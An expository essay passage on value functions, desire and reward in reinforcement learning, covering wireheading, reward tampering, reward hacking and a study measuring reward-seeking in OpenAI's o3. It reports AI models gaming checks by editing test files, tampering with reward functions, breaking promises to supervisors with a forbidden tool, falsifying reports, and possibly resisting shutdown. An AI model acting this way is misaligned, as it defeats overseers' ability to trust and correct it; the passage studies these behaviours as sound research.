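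In his exchange with Byrnes about value functions, Demski suggested reading them in Jeffrey's way, so that the value of a state is the expected utility of the event that the agent ends up in it. Demski defends the underlying framework, which Jeffrey developed with the mathematician Ethan Bolker, in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*. In the usual picture, an agent assigns a utility to every complete way the world could be and averages these to get expected utilities. Demski argues that the agent can instead rate events directly, as long as the ratings fit together as the averaging formula requires.

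Demski gives the example of a button that is worth 10 if the agent ever presses it and −10 if it never does. The agent would have to inspect an endless future to work out the utility of a world in which the button is never pressed. But if it thinks there is a 90% chance that it will eventually press the button, it can rate its situation at 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8, and lower the rating each day that it fails to press. TD learning also adjusts its estimates without evaluating a complete future. But a TD learner's estimates are expectations of a specific quantity, the return, and can be proved wrong by the rewards it receives, whereas Demski's framework allows expectations that are not estimates of any more basic quantity.

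It also has an odd feature that matters for separating belief from desire. As Alan Hájek and Philip Pettit (2004) note in *Desire Beyond Belief*, different pairs of probabilities and desirabilities can represent the same agent equally well. Here are two descriptions of an agent that will receive either a prize or a fine:

| | Probability of prize | Probability of fine | Desirability of prize | Desirability of fine |
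|---|---|---|---|---|
| First description | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | −1 |
| Second description | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.67 | −2 |

The first agent seems less confident and the second seems more afraid of the fine. Both rate their overall situation at 0 and rank the prize above it and the fine below it. We get the second description from the first by multiplying each probability by 1 + Des/2 and dividing each desirability by the same amount. This leaves the ranking of all events unchanged, even if we split the prize and the fine into many more specific outcomes.

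An agent's preferences among events therefore don't settle how much of a rating is belief and how much is desire. An engineer can separate the two in a reinforcement learner by counting how often the door leads to pizza and looking up the reward for pizza in the program, but that information is outside the value function. If the agent has stored only the number 0.55, the table contains neither a belief about pizza nor a liking for it.

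### Lewis's argument against desire as belief

If a value estimate is an expectation and also moves the agent, it looks like a belief that motivates by itself. The philosopher David Lewis famously argued against something similar. *Desire as belief* (1999, first published in 1988) defends the view, associated with David Hume, that only desires move us, while beliefs show us how to satisfy them. Lewis imagines an opponent who describes a vote on which of two philosophers to hire. Neiss is an old friend and pleasant company. Meane is neither, but is slightly better at philosophy, and the voter reluctantly chooses Meane. The opponent thinks a belief about what would be good has overcome desire. Lewis replies that the voter does have a desire to hire the best candidate, but a cold one, without enthusiasm.

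Lewis then turned the opposing view into a precise thesis, that a rational person desires something exactly as much as they believe it would be good. If A is the claim that Meane gets the job, and Å is the claim that this would be good, the thesis is

Des(A) = P(Å)

with desirability on a scale from 0 to 1. Hájek and Pettit set out the simpler refutation that Lewis published in 1996. The thesis must continue to hold when the person learns that A is true, and at that point the desirability of A should equal P(Å|A), the probability that hiring Meane is good given that it happens. If merely learning that A is true doesn't change how desirable it is, then P(Å) must equal P(Å|A). But a rational person can't keep these two equal while learning from ordinary evidence.

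Suppose the voter thinks there is a 50% chance that Meane gets the job and, independently, a 50% chance that this would be good. Each of the four combinations has a probability of 25%. Someone reliable tells the voter that at least one of the two claims is true. This rules out one combination, and the other three now have a probability of one third each. P(Å) is now two thirds, but P(Å|A) is still one half. So the thesis requires the desire to be two thirds now and to fall to one half when the voter hears that Meane got the job, which contradicts the assumption that this news does not change the desire.

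Richard Bradley and H. Orri Stefánsson (2015), in *Desire, Expectation and Invariance*, reject that assumption. They point out that in Jeffrey's theory a proposition's desirability reflects how welcome the news of its truth would be, and someone who is almost certain to survive the day would not be very excited to hear that they will. In reinforcement learning, the advantage, Q − V, behaves like this. In the task where going left earns 1 and going right earns 0, the Q value of going left is always 1. If an agent goes left half the time, the state's value is 0.5 and the advantage of going left is 0.5. If it goes left 90% of the time, the advantage is 0.1, and if it always goes left, the advantage is 0.

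Bradley and Stefánsson think the thesis is false anyway. In their example, two friends, Ann and Bob, fall overboard. We are nearly certain that it would be good to save Ann, so by the thesis our desire to save her is close to 1. Saving both seems about twice as desirable, but the thesis equates desire with a probability, which cannot exceed 1.

The example shows that goodness must come in degrees. In *Desire, belief and expectation*, John Broome (1991) had already proposed that a rational person desires things in proportion to their expected goodness. He argued that this is consistent with decision theory and that Hume's followers and opponents should both accept it. A value function has the same form, with return in place of goodness. If an action brings a return of 2 with probability 0.2, a return of 1 with probability 0.3 and otherwise nothing, its value is 0.2 × 2 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.7.

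In games where a win earns 1 and a loss earns 0, a value is a conditional probability of winning, so Lewis's argument does not undermine value functions there. Suppose that going forward wins 90% of the time, going back never wins, and the agent does each half the time. Its overall chance of winning is 0.45, but the Q value for going forward is 0.9, the chance of winning given that it goes forward. Lewis split his opponent's thesis into two claims, that Des(A) equals P(Å|A) and that P(Å|A) equals P(Å). He refuted the second, but a Q value requires only the first.

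Hájek and Pettit found another way to avoid the argument's conclusion. The argument requires "A would be good" to express the same claim whatever the agent's state of mind. If what counts as good depends partly on the agent, the claim can change with the agent's beliefs, and the contradiction doesn't arise. The correct value of a state similarly depends on the agent's policy.

Lewis's argument doesn't rule out treating expected reward as a desire, but Broome's formula doesn't establish that it is one. The formula connects desire to expected goodness, so someone would still have to show that the agent treats reward as good. In the cocaine example, Byrnes expected the drug to be intensely rewarding but did not want it.

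### Desire as what counts as a reward

Timothy Schroeder, in *Three Faces of Desire* (2004) and in later work with Nomy Arpaly, places desire in the reward system instead. People who desire something tend to pursue it, to feel pleasure when they get it, and to treat it as a reward. Schroeder holds that desiring something is treating it as a reward, and that the pursuit and the pleasure are usual effects of the desire. By treating something as a reward, he means representing it in a way that tends to produce a learning signal. On this view, value estimates only predict how far the agent's desires will be satisfied.

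Juanda Tan defends this theory in *Can machines have desires?* and applies it to computers. Tan uses the philosopher Galen Strawson's Weather Watchers to argue that desire isn't a tendency to act. These imaginary creatures can't move, but they hope for sunshine and dread storms. Tan also cites a 1991 experiment to argue that desire isn't a tendency to feel pleasure. Hospitalized heroin addicts could earn an injection by pressing a lever 3,000 times within 45 minutes. They did so for a dose of morphine so small that they rated it worthless, but not for salt water.

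Tan argues that actor-critic systems can represent things as rewards and so can plausibly have desires. On the corridor agent's first walk, reaching the pizza produces a TD error of 1, and the update makes the actor more likely to repeat the steps that led there. On this account, the agent desires the pizza, and its estimate of 0.9 at A is a forecast. Tan requires the learning to make the system better able to get whatever produced the signal. This excludes the Critterbot's forecasts of motor current, which improved with experience but didn't help the robot get any current.

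The theory is hard to apply here for two reasons. In the textbook picture, reward comes from the environment. The program that detects the pizza may use map coordinates that the agent never sees, so the agent represents the pizza as a reward only if we count that program as part of the agent. Reward and forecast are also harder to separate than the theory suggests. On the second walk, the step from A to B produced a learning signal of 0.45 without any reward, because the critic had learned to predict reward from B. A defender of the theory could call this a desire for B as a means to the pizza, but then the value function contains desires after all.

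If an engineer ends training by switching off the rewards and the updates, the agent still walks to the pizza, but nothing in it produces a learning signal. The theory implies that it has stopped wanting the pizza, although its behavior hasn't changed. A defender can accept this, since the theory never defined desire by behavior. But if we can imagine the Weather Watchers, who want sunshine and can't act, we can also imagine creatures that want sunshine and can't learn. Tan replies that learning gives the deepest explanation of the whole pattern of reward, much as chemical structure explains the familiar properties of water, so learning is what reward essentially is. But if that kind of explanation outweighs the imagined creatures that can't learn, the Weather Watchers are weak evidence too.

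### Goals that come from a history

In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, Patrick Butlin (2022) avoids the problem about the end of training by looking at how a system came to behave as it does. He asks why reinforcement learners seem to be agents while image classifiers don't, and begins with the philosopher Fred Dretske's account of action. A bird that finds red pellets tasty learns to peck when its visual system is in a certain state, partly because that state correlates with red pellets. For Dretske, this makes the pecking an action. Butlin objects that AlexNet, an image classifier, also meets this condition, because it learns to output "panda" when it is in an internal state that correlates with pictures of pandas.

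According to Butlin, AlexNet lacks instrumental behavior. Its answer to one picture doesn't affect which picture comes next, and its training compares each answer with the correct one. A reinforcement learner's actions, by contrast, affect what it encounters later, and it learns to take some of them because they make later rewards possible. Butlin concludes that such systems are agents and that this kind of learning history gives them goals.

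In his account, the goal belongs to the whole system, and Q-learning is one way to acquire it. An actor whose critic has been deleted could still have a goal, and so could a model that never had a critic. The account is less helpful for identifying the goal, since a history in which pizza and reward always came together could ground a goal of getting either one.

Haas, whose coffee example separates reward from value, finds evaluation in both. She describes reward as the intrinsic desirability that an agent's objective assigns to a state. An engineer decides what is rewarding for a machine. No one does this for an animal, so Haas assumes that minds assign rewards to what they sense, through a process below the level of the whole person. She leaves open how they do it. She also describes research that uses people's choices to infer the subjective value of each option, which puts very different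 things on a common scale. For example, a larger payment loses subjective value as the task that earns it becomes more demanding.

In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, the philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx (2025) draws a similar distinction but counts an outcome's total value as what a person values or desires. That total is the outcome's intrinsic value plus the difference it makes to other things the person values. In one example, Miriam gets a flu shot because she doesn't want the flu. Suppose the shot lowers her risk of flu from 25% to 5%, having the flu is worth −10, and the shot itself is worth −0.5. The shot prevents an expected loss of 0.2 × 10 = 2, so its total value is 1.5. Miriam wants the shot, but an observer who concluded that she finds shots rewarding would misunderstand her.

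### Reward as evidence

In a later talk, *Evidentialism about Reward*, de Font-Reaulx (2026) argues that standard reinforcement learning uses reward both as the signal that updates value estimates and as what the agent tries to maximize. In people, it is hard to find one thing that plays both roles. If reward is an innate signal triggered by things like food and injury, it can update value estimates, but then science and love matter only as ways of getting more of the signal. If reward is instead the achievement of goals a person has acquired, such as proving a theorem, we have to explain how the person acquired them. The natural explanation is learning, but learning requires already having something to aim at.

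He proposes that reward signals are evidence about a further quantity, which he calls basic value. He compares them to signals from the retina, which help a person judge an object's distance. The judgment is about the distance, not about the retina. In the same way, the taste of a donut is evidence that eating donuts is worthwhile, and other evidence can outweigh it. Someone who reads that a donut has 600 calories may want it less without eating it first. A manufactured reward signal would be misleading evidence, like an optical illusion.

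If the signal equals basic value on average, ordinary TD learning still converges to the right estimates under standard conditions. Suppose the pizza has a basic value of 1, and the signal is 0.5 on half the walks and 1.5 on the other half. With a learning rate that shrinks over time, the estimate for B settles at 1. But if the signal is always 2 because it responds only to sugar, the estimate settles at 2.

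The corridor agent has no information about the pizza's worth except the signal, so it can't treat the signal as misleading. It would form the same estimates and behave the same way whether the signal was evidence of basic value or the reward itself. The distinction matters only for an agent with another source of information, like the person who reads the label. De Font-Reaulx defines basic value by its role in motivation and doesn't claim that anything in the world corresponds to it. In his example, Kurt tries to maximize holiness, and we can explain what Kurt does even if nothing is holy.

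Aronowitz argues that some of what an agent values lies in how it divides up its options, rather than in its rewards or value estimates. Her example is Masha, who has given up the religious law she grew up with but still plans lunch by asking herself whether to have meat or dairy. Someone with the same tastes who asked "spicy or not?" might end up with a different lunch. Similarly, an agent whose states don't distinguish a real pizza from a plastic one can't assign them different values, whatever its rewards are.

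### Reading a policy as a value function

A piece of mathematics suggests that a value function may survive in the policy even after an engineer deletes the critic. In maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, the agent maximizes reward plus a bonus for keeping its choices varied. The temperature, τ (tau), sets the size of the bonus. The best policy then gives each action a probability proportional to e^(Q/τ), where Q includes the bonuses the agent expects later. To make the probabilities sum to 1, we divide by their total. If we define V(s) as τ times the natural logarithm of that total, taking logarithms gives

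ln π(a|s) = (Q(s, a) − V(s)) / τ

So the logarithm of an action's probability is its advantage divided by the temperature. For example, if left has a Q value of 1 and right has a Q value of 0, the best policy is as follows:

| Temperature | V | Probability of left | Probability of right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.313 | 73.1% | 26.9% |
| 0.5 | 1.063 | 88.1% | 11.9% |
| 0.1 | 1.000 | 99.995% | 0.005% |

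The equation also works in reverse, so anyone who knows the temperature can work out from the policy alone how much better one action is than another. The logarithm of 73.1 ÷ 26.9 is 1, which at a temperature of 1 is the difference between the two Q values. When engineers train language models, they often penalize changes from the original model instead of adding a bonus for variety. The left side of the equation is then the logarithm of the ratio of the new probability to the old one.

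This weakens the argument that an agent without a critic has no value estimates. If training has reached the ideal policy, the action probabilities still encode the comparisons between actions. These probabilities also pass the action test automatically, because changing them changes what the agent does.

But the equation can't show that an agent wants reward, because we can make it true of any policy that gives every action some probability by inventing a reward equal to τ ln π(a|s) for each action. V is then 0 everywhere, Q equals the invented reward, and the policy is the best one for that reward. For example, a loaded die doesn't want to land on six, but the equation can be made true of it too. If the die lands on six half the time and on each other number 10% of the time, then at a temperature of 1 its "Q value" for six is higher than the others by ln 5, or about 1.61.

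Even when a policy did come from training on reward, we can't tell from the policy which reward was used. Suppose an engineer stops rewarding the corridor agent for reaching the pizza. Instead, the agent earns 0.9 for stepping from A to B, loses 0.1 for each step it stays at B and loses 1 for going back to A. The Q values of all the actions at B fall by 1, so the differences between them stay the same, and the Q values at A don't change. The ideal policy is therefore the same as before at every temperature, and the agent still walks to the pizza.

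Real policies can also differ from the ideal one. The CoinRun actor, read as a value function, assigns a higher value to moving right than to going to the coin, even though only the coin ever earned it a reward.

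## Whether reward itself is the thing valued

If an agent uses a value estimate to choose its moves, the estimate passes the action test, but we still don't know what the agent values. As long as reward and pizza always come together in the corridor, we can't tell from the agent's behavior there which one it values.

### A button that sets the reward to maximum

Suppose someone installs a button at A. Each press sets the reward for that step to 1, the highest the program allows, and leaves the agent where it is. The agent has never pressed the button, but it plans with an accurate model of the corridor, so it can predict what a press would do.

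One kind of planner predicts the future reward signal and picks the plan with the highest discounted total. Walking to the pizza scores 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. Pressing the button forever scores 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, so this planner chooses the button.

Another kind of planner predicts where each plan leads and scores the result with its current values. Suppose it values only the pizza and the way to it, since nothing else earned a reward in training. Pressing the button leaves the agent at A one step later, which scores 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Walking still scores 0.9, so this planner goes to the pizza. It can predict the reward signal as well as the first planner can, including the return of 10 from pressing forever, but it doesn't use that prediction to choose.

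The object test therefore gives opposite results for two agents with the same training record. The result can also change over time. Suppose the second planner is still learning, keeps an estimate for each action, and presses the button once by accident. It receives a reward of 1 and is still at A, so the press is worth 1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 1.81, compared with its estimate of 0.81. With a learning rate of 0.5, the estimate rises to 1.31. This exceeds the 0.9 for walking, so the agent keeps pressing, and the estimate rises toward 10.

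An agent is wireheading when it acts to obtain the reward signal directly. The term comes from a 1954 experiment by James Olds and Peter Milner, in which rats pushed a bar to send electric current into their own brains.

### Predicting the signal or scoring the outcome

Demski explains the difference between the two planners with a box that calculates reward, drawing on a 2011 paper by Daniel Dewey about agents that learn what to value. The first planner learns to predict the box's output and plans to raise it. If it discovers that it can alter the box, it will. The second planner, which Demski calls an observation-utility maximizer, uses the current box to rate possible futures, including those in which it has altered the box, so altering the box does not in itself raise a future's rating. Demski compares this to the difference between using a word and mentioning it.

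Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, call the second design "current-RF optimization" (RF stands for reward function) and credit the idea to Dewey and several others. In their running example, an agent on a grid pushes objects into a goal area and earns 1 for each diamond there and −1 for each rock. Suppose there are one diamond and three rocks, and the agent could rewrite the function so that rocks also earn 1. Pushing all four objects into the goal area would then earn 4 per step, so an agent that maximizes the future signal has a reason to rewrite the function. An agent that rates the same scene with its current function gets 1 − 3 = −2, so it leaves the function alone. In *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, Everitt, Kumar and Hutter recommend the design because it solves a clearly stated problem,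 so developers don't have to guess which agents are safe.

Having an agent judge outcomes by its current values doesn't prevent every kind of tampering. An agent may leave its reward function intact and feed it false information, which Everitt and colleagues treat as a separate kind of tampering with its own remedies. For example, if the corridor agent's values respond to camera images, a photograph of a pizza taped over the lens could score as well as a real pizza, even though the agent would still be using its current values.

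Bill Hibbard's remedy is to define an agent's utility over its model of the world instead of its observations. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (2013), he says this is also why he doesn't become a methamphetamine addict. Using his model of the world, he predicts that addiction would stop him from valuing his health and his family, and he judges that future by his current values. Such an agent needs an accurate model, but Hibbard thinks a bad model would cause simpler disasters first; for example, he might shoot himself if he mistook a pistol for a hair dryer.

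### Reward as evidence about a utility function

So far the second planner has started with values that someone gave it or that training formed. Dewey also described a value learner, an agent that starts without knowing which utility function is right. It assigns a probability to each candidate and revises the probabilities as it observes more. The online post *Value learners & wireheading* explains that such an agent has to judge an action by what it will believe about utility afterward. The post argues that the agent can't gain by physically editing its probabilities to favor a utility function that is easy to satisfy, because a fixed rule determines how each history of actions and observations changes those probabilities.

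But the agent may still be able to tamper with the observations. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, study a value learner whose evidence is the reward signal. This resembles de Font-Reaulx's proposal that reward is evidence of basic value, but it comes with explicit formulas. They first define two simpler agents. A reinforcement learning agent rates an action a by the reward r it expects to observe, and a utility agent rates it by the utility u of the state s it expects to bring about:

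V_RL(a) = Σ P(s|a) P(r|s) r

V_u(a) = Σ P(s|a) u(s)

The observed reward doesn't appear in the second formula, so the utility agent gains nothing by faking it. Everitt and Hutter compare faking reward to entering the philosopher Robert Nozick's experience machine, which gives its user pleasant delusions. Their reinforcement learning agent would enter the machine, unlike their utility agent.

A value learner is meant to use reward as evidence about the true utility function. Suppose it plays chess and thinks there is a two-thirds chance that losing is worth −1 and a one-third chance that losing is worth +1. A neutral position is worth 0 either way. The agent could lose on purpose and rig its sensor to report a reward of 1. Because it assumes that reward equals true utility, it would then be certain that losing is worth +1. It would therefore rate this plan at 1, higher than a neutral position.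 Everitt and Hutter prove that this agent always rates actions exactly as the reinforcement learning agent does, so treating reward as evidence doesn't prevent wireheading.

Everitt and Hutter add the constraint that the agent may take an action only if the probability it assigns to each reward matches the probability implied by its beliefs about utility. With the rigged sensor, the agent is certain of a reward of 1, but its beliefs about utility imply a probability of only one third, so the constraint rules out the plan. Losing without touching the sensor is still allowed, but it scores ⅔ × (−1) + ⅓ × 1 = −⅓, so the agent prefers the neutral position. Everitt and Hutter compare the forbidden plan to checking the fridge for milk while holding a picture of milk in front of your eyes.

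In a small simulation with 20 states, the reinforcement learning agent always chose a state where its sensor showed the maximum reward of 3. Under most settings, the constraint limited the value learner to states where the sensor was accurate. The proof and the simulation both cover an agent that acts only once. The method also needs two sets of beliefs that agree whenever the sensor is working, which would be hard to arrange in a large system.

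### Weak and strong wireheading drives

An engineer can design either kind of planner. But when an agent's values come from training, what it ends up valuing depends on how the learning went. Byrnes thinks a brain-like AI would be closer to the planner that uses its current values, except that reward would keep adjusting those values.

He distinguishes a weak wireheading drive, which is wanting a higher reward signal other things being equal, from a strong one, which is being willing to do anything to get it. He thinks almost all people have the weak drive, roughly the desire to feel good, but not the strong one, because they also care about other things. On his account, an agent can want reward only if it has a concept of reward and learning has attached value to that concept. The weak drive is hard to avoid altogether, but the strong one is easy to avoid because it's enough that learning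 has at some point attached value to anything else.

One of Byrnes's two reasons for expecting the concept of reward to get little of the credit is timing. An agent reaching for a pizza is probably thinking about pizza when the reward arrives, so the concept of pizza gets the credit. The agent thinks about its reward signal having gone up only afterward, if at all.

The other reason is that the first concept to predict a reward well keeps the credit, as "eating candy" did in his example of the red wrappers. Suppose an agent's estimate is the sum of the values of the concepts it has in mind, and after each pizza every one of those concepts moves by half of the error. At first the agent thinks only of pizza. Later it forms a concept of reward and has both in mind at every meal. The value that the concept of reward ends up with depends on how late it appeared:

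| Pizzas eaten before the concept of reward appears | Value of "pizza" by then | Error left to explain | Final value of "reward" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.875 | 0.125 | 0.063 |
| 10 | 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.0005 |

After ten pizzas, the agent would rate reward without pizza at 0.0005 and pizza without reward at 0.9995. Its wireheading drive is so weak that almost any other consideration would outweigh it. If the agent had the concepts of both pizza and reward from the start, it would rate them equally.

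This protection is weaker when the agent keeps finding new sources of reward. Suppose the agent that has eaten ten pizzas discovers soup, which also earns a reward of 1, and thinks about reward as it takes the first spoonful. Soup has no value yet, so the error is almost 1, and the concept of reward receives half of it. If the agent alternates between soup and pizza, the values settle at about one third for reward and two thirds for each food. With eight new foods instead of one, they settle at about 0.8 for reward and 0.2 for each food, and the agent would prefer reward without food to food without reward. The concept of reward gains value because it is the only concept present at every meal. This result depends on the agent thinking about reward each time it tries something new, and Byrnes's point about timing gives us reason to doubt that it does.

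Byrnes also argues that we should not want the learning to finish. If the estimates came to match the reward in every situation, including those with the button, the planner that uses its current values would rate pressing forever at 10 and start pressing, so wireheading would return. But the estimates start out random, and without some convergence the reward could not shape what the agent wants, a dilemma Byrnes calls a Catch-22. He also thinks a wireheading AI could do harm, because it could foresee that people would switch the button off and might act to stop them.

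### Turner's argument about policy gradients

Turner, whose definition of a reward optimizer supplies the object test, argued in 2022 that trained agents generally don't pursue reward. He was writing about policy-gradient methods such as PPO, which use reward to adjust an actor's parameters and don't give it a model of its surroundings to plan with. Turner suggested replacing the word "reward" with "cognition-updater", because "reward" sounds like something an agent would want.

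In Turner's example, a person trains a robot by pressing a button each time it puts trash in a can. The robot's decisions come to depend on things like recognizing trash and picking it up. If the robot later worked out that the button causes the updates, it could press the button itself. Doing so would make it more likely to press the button again, and it would eventually press buttons instead of clearing up trash. A robot that cares about clearing up trash has no reason to press the button, and some reason to avoid it. Turner thinks people usually avoid wireheading for the same reason. For example, someone who loves dogs doesn't want to become a person who cares only about a reward signal.

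One objection is that training selects for agents that collect a lot of reward, so it should produce agents that want reward. Turner answers that evolution selected for passing on genes, and people mostly don't aim at that. Selecting for reward selects equally for anything that always comes with it. If the agent earns a reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object, then training selects just as strongly for reaching red objects.

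Another objection rests on proofs that certain algorithms converge on the policy with the most reward. These proofs assume that the agent tries everything often enough. Turner points out that, under this assumption, a learning algorithm could make anyone a drug addict, because the high value of a drug on the other side of the world would spread back, step by step, to wherever they are now. Real agents don't try everything, and a careful one could decline to try the button. An accidental press early in training is a real problem for the argument, as the jump from 0.81 to 1.31 showed. Turner advises keeping the button out of reach until the agent can understand what pressing it would do.

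He accepted that some agents could want reward. He agreed that AIXI, a theoretical agent defined to maximize reward, would seize control of its reward signal. He also granted that broad training might strengthen thoughts about reward, because every task would reinforce them, while habits specific to one task would be reinforced only occasionally, as in the example with many foods.

In 2025, Turner withdrew one of his reasons, the assumption that an agent knows nothing about reward early in training and so forms other motives first. Before reinforcement learning begins, a language model has already read text about reward and about AI systems that pursue it. It can think about reward from the first step, and training can reinforce those thoughts. That puts it in the top row of the table above, where the concept of reward is present before the first pizza. Turner now considers reward optimization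 more likely than he did in 2022, though he still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't produce it spontaneously.

### An actor that learns to follow reward

The pseudonymous writer Gwern argues that a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms, including the policy-gradient methods that Turner had in mind, produce agents that optimize reward. A training method with no model of the world and no goal can still produce a network that has both.

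Gwern's example is a choice between two levers, one of which gives a reward of 1. A simple network with no inputs learns to pull the left lever. If the engineer stops training and then switches which lever gives the reward, the network keeps pulling the left one forever. A network with memory can be trained in the same way, except that the engineer occasionally switches the levers' rewards during training and shows the network its past rewards. After a switch, this network pulls the wrong lever perhaps five times and then changes to the other, even though its parameters are frozen.

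Switching levers after five unrewarded pulls can come from weighing evidence. Suppose the better lever gives a reward 80% of the time and the worse one 20%, and the odds of a recent swap start at 1 to 500. An unrewarded pull of the lever that had been better is four times as likely if the levers have been swapped. After four such pulls in a row, the odds of a swap are 256 to 500, so staying is still better. After five, they are 1,024 to 500, so switching is better. Training rewards a network for behaving as if it did this calculation, even though nobody programmed it to.

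Unlike the corridor actor, the network with memory receives the reward as an input. If someone fed it false zeros while the left lever was giving reward, it would switch to the right lever, so its choices depend on that input. This is an exception to the claim that policy-gradient training only instills habits. But the levers lead to nothing except reward, so the network could not have learned to pursue something else, such as a pizza. The example shows that such training can produce a network that pursues reward, but it does not show how often this happens when reward comes with something else in the world.

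Gwern also makes the converse point that a planner can train a simple habit so that it doesn't have to plan, and the habit then operates without regard to reward. What a trained agent pursues therefore depends on the tasks, the data, the amount of computing power and the length of training, and can't be inferred from the name of the training algorithm.

### Reward hacking

Language models often score well without doing what their developers intended, and many people took this as proof that Turner was wrong. He replied in 2025 that the usual name for this behavior, "reward hacking", covers two different things. In specification gaming, a model finds an unintended solution that scores well, such as writing the expected test answers into its code. In reward optimization, it pursues the reward signal for its own sake, for example by overwriting the program that calculates its reward. Turner says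 that his argument was about reward optimization, and that nearly everything researchers have observed is specification gaming.

Turner cites an experiment in which Anthropic trained models on increasingly serious kinds of gaming and then gave them the chance to rewrite their own reward function. The models did this in well under 1% of about 33,000 trials. This supports his prediction about tampering, but a model could care about reward without seeing tampering as a way to get it. He acknowledges that researchers lack a reliable test of why a model chose an action. Even a model that writes "to get higher reward, I should do X" may be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, repeating something it has read about AI systems, or pursuing reward as a means to something else.

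He has said he would be proven wrong if a system chose a higher reward signal over completing the task, after standard training that didn't tell it to maximize reward. The system would have to do this more than 70% of the time across varied tasks. It would also have to try to influence the signal itself, not merely find an unintended way to complete the task.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

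*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, tests a model's motive more directly than reading its reasoning does. A model that aims to please its users behaves like one that aims to please its grader, the automatic process that scores its answers, as long as the grader rewards what users want. The researchers therefore changed what the model believed about its grader and observed whether its behavior changed accordingly.

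The researchers trained models on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts written as if a certain fact were true. The documents described what the grader and others preferred but never showed an AI acting on it, so the model could not copy the behavior. The researchers used this method because a capable model may suspect a test if the prompt simply states the grader's preferences. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, their shorter account of the study, gives an example in which a model saw a request for a random odd number next to a stray note about a grader that rewarded even ones, and answered 4. Other models that saw such notes recognized a trap and sided with the user.

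Changing only one belief would leave the result ambiguous. If a model learns that graders reward list comprehensions (a compact way to build a list in Python) and starts writing them, it may have concluded that users like them too. So the researchers trained two copies of each model. One copy learned that the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer ordinary loops, and the other learned the reverse. They then measured how much more often the first copy wrote comprehensions than the second. For example, rates of 80% and 30% would give a gap of 50 percentage points toward the grader's preference, while a model that followed its users would have a negative gap.

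The researchers applied this to four versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at different points in one reinforcement learning run without safety training. They tested three coding style choices and set the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in favor of the grader grew from the early version to the late one in all three pairings. The gap changed comparatively little when the documents set two of the other parties against each other. If the late version were merely better at absorbing documents, those gaps should have grown too.

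They then tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but it could finish its task only by breaking the promise. In one copy, the documents said that the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. In the other copy, the documents said the opposite.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward finishing | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward honesty | Gap |
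|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version of the model already broke its promise about 87% of the time before it saw any of the documents, so learning that the grader rewards finishing changed little. But learning that the grader rewards honesty made the model keep its word, even though the same documents said that leadership wanted the task done. A second test, in which the model was under pressure to falsify a regulatory report, showed the same pattern.

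The measure also responded to training that should affect it. Redwood Research, a safety organization, had trained two models on programming tasks until they learned to cheat by editing the test files. In one, based on OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the average gap in favor of the grader rose from 33 to 86 points on short programming tasks. In the other, based on Kimi K2.5, it rose only from 2 to 15, and Redwood had independently judged that this model developed a weaker tendency to cheat. The result was less clear for a model that Højmark and colleagues trained to please users. It favored users on the short tasks but leaned slightly toward the grader on three other sets, which they attribute to the training not working well.

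In his cocaine example, Byrnes has read that the drug is intensely rewarding but feels no pull toward it. The late o3 model, by contrast, started to act differently after learning from documents what its grader rewards, without receiving any reward for doing so. This is a positive result on the correction test for facts about reward, as we would expect from the planner that could read about blue fruit and set off to find some. The comparison is imperfect because the model's "reading" was a round of training that changed its parameters and may have had other effects.

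The study is evidence about a policy's aims. The researchers measured what the model wrote and did, but didn't examine a critic or look for value estimates inside the model. The study covers only one training run and mostly short programming tasks. Its definition of reward-seeking includes both a model that wants the grader's approval for its own sake and one that seeks approval to avoid being retrained. The object test can't separate these two cases either. The promise-breaking also doesn't meet Turner's conditions for reward optimization, because the model used a forbidden tool to complete its task and left the grader alone.

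## What dopamine experiments show about predicting and wanting

The o3 study looked only at behavior, but neuroscientists have been recording inside animal brains for decades. One of their findings, about dopamine, is a main reason for thinking that brains learn value functions. Dopamine is a chemical that certain brain cells release to influence other cells. The classic recordings fit the TD error, which is narrower than the measure of how good things are that popular accounts often describe. Other experiments tie dopamine to wanting.

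### Juice, a light and a missing reward

Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997), in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, interpreted recordings from single dopamine cells in monkeys. In one task, a monkey had to touch a lever after a light came on, and then received a drop of fruit juice. Early in training, most cells fired a short burst just after the juice. After several days, the monkey reached for the lever as soon as the light appeared. The cells now fired a burst at the light and kept to their normal rate when the juice arrived. If the monkey made a mistake and got no juice, the cells' firing fell well below the normal rate when the juice was due.

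The TD error has the same pattern. Suppose the juice is worth 1 and arrives three steps after the light, with a discount factor of 0.9. The light comes on at unpredictable times, so the value estimate just before it is close to 0. After training, the numbers are as follows:

| Event | Value estimate after the event | TD error | Dopamine cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light comes on | 0.81 | 0.9 × 0.81 − 0 = 0.73 | Burst |
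| First step of waiting | 0.9 | 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.81 = 0 | Normal rate |
| Second step of waiting | 1 | 0.9 × 1 − 0.9 = 0 | Normal rate |
| Juice arrives | 0 | 1 + 0 − 1 = 0 | Normal rate |
| Juice fails to arrive | 0 | 0 + 0 − 1 = −1 | Dip |

Before training, every estimate is 0, so the light produces no error and the juice produces an error of 1, which matches the early bursts.

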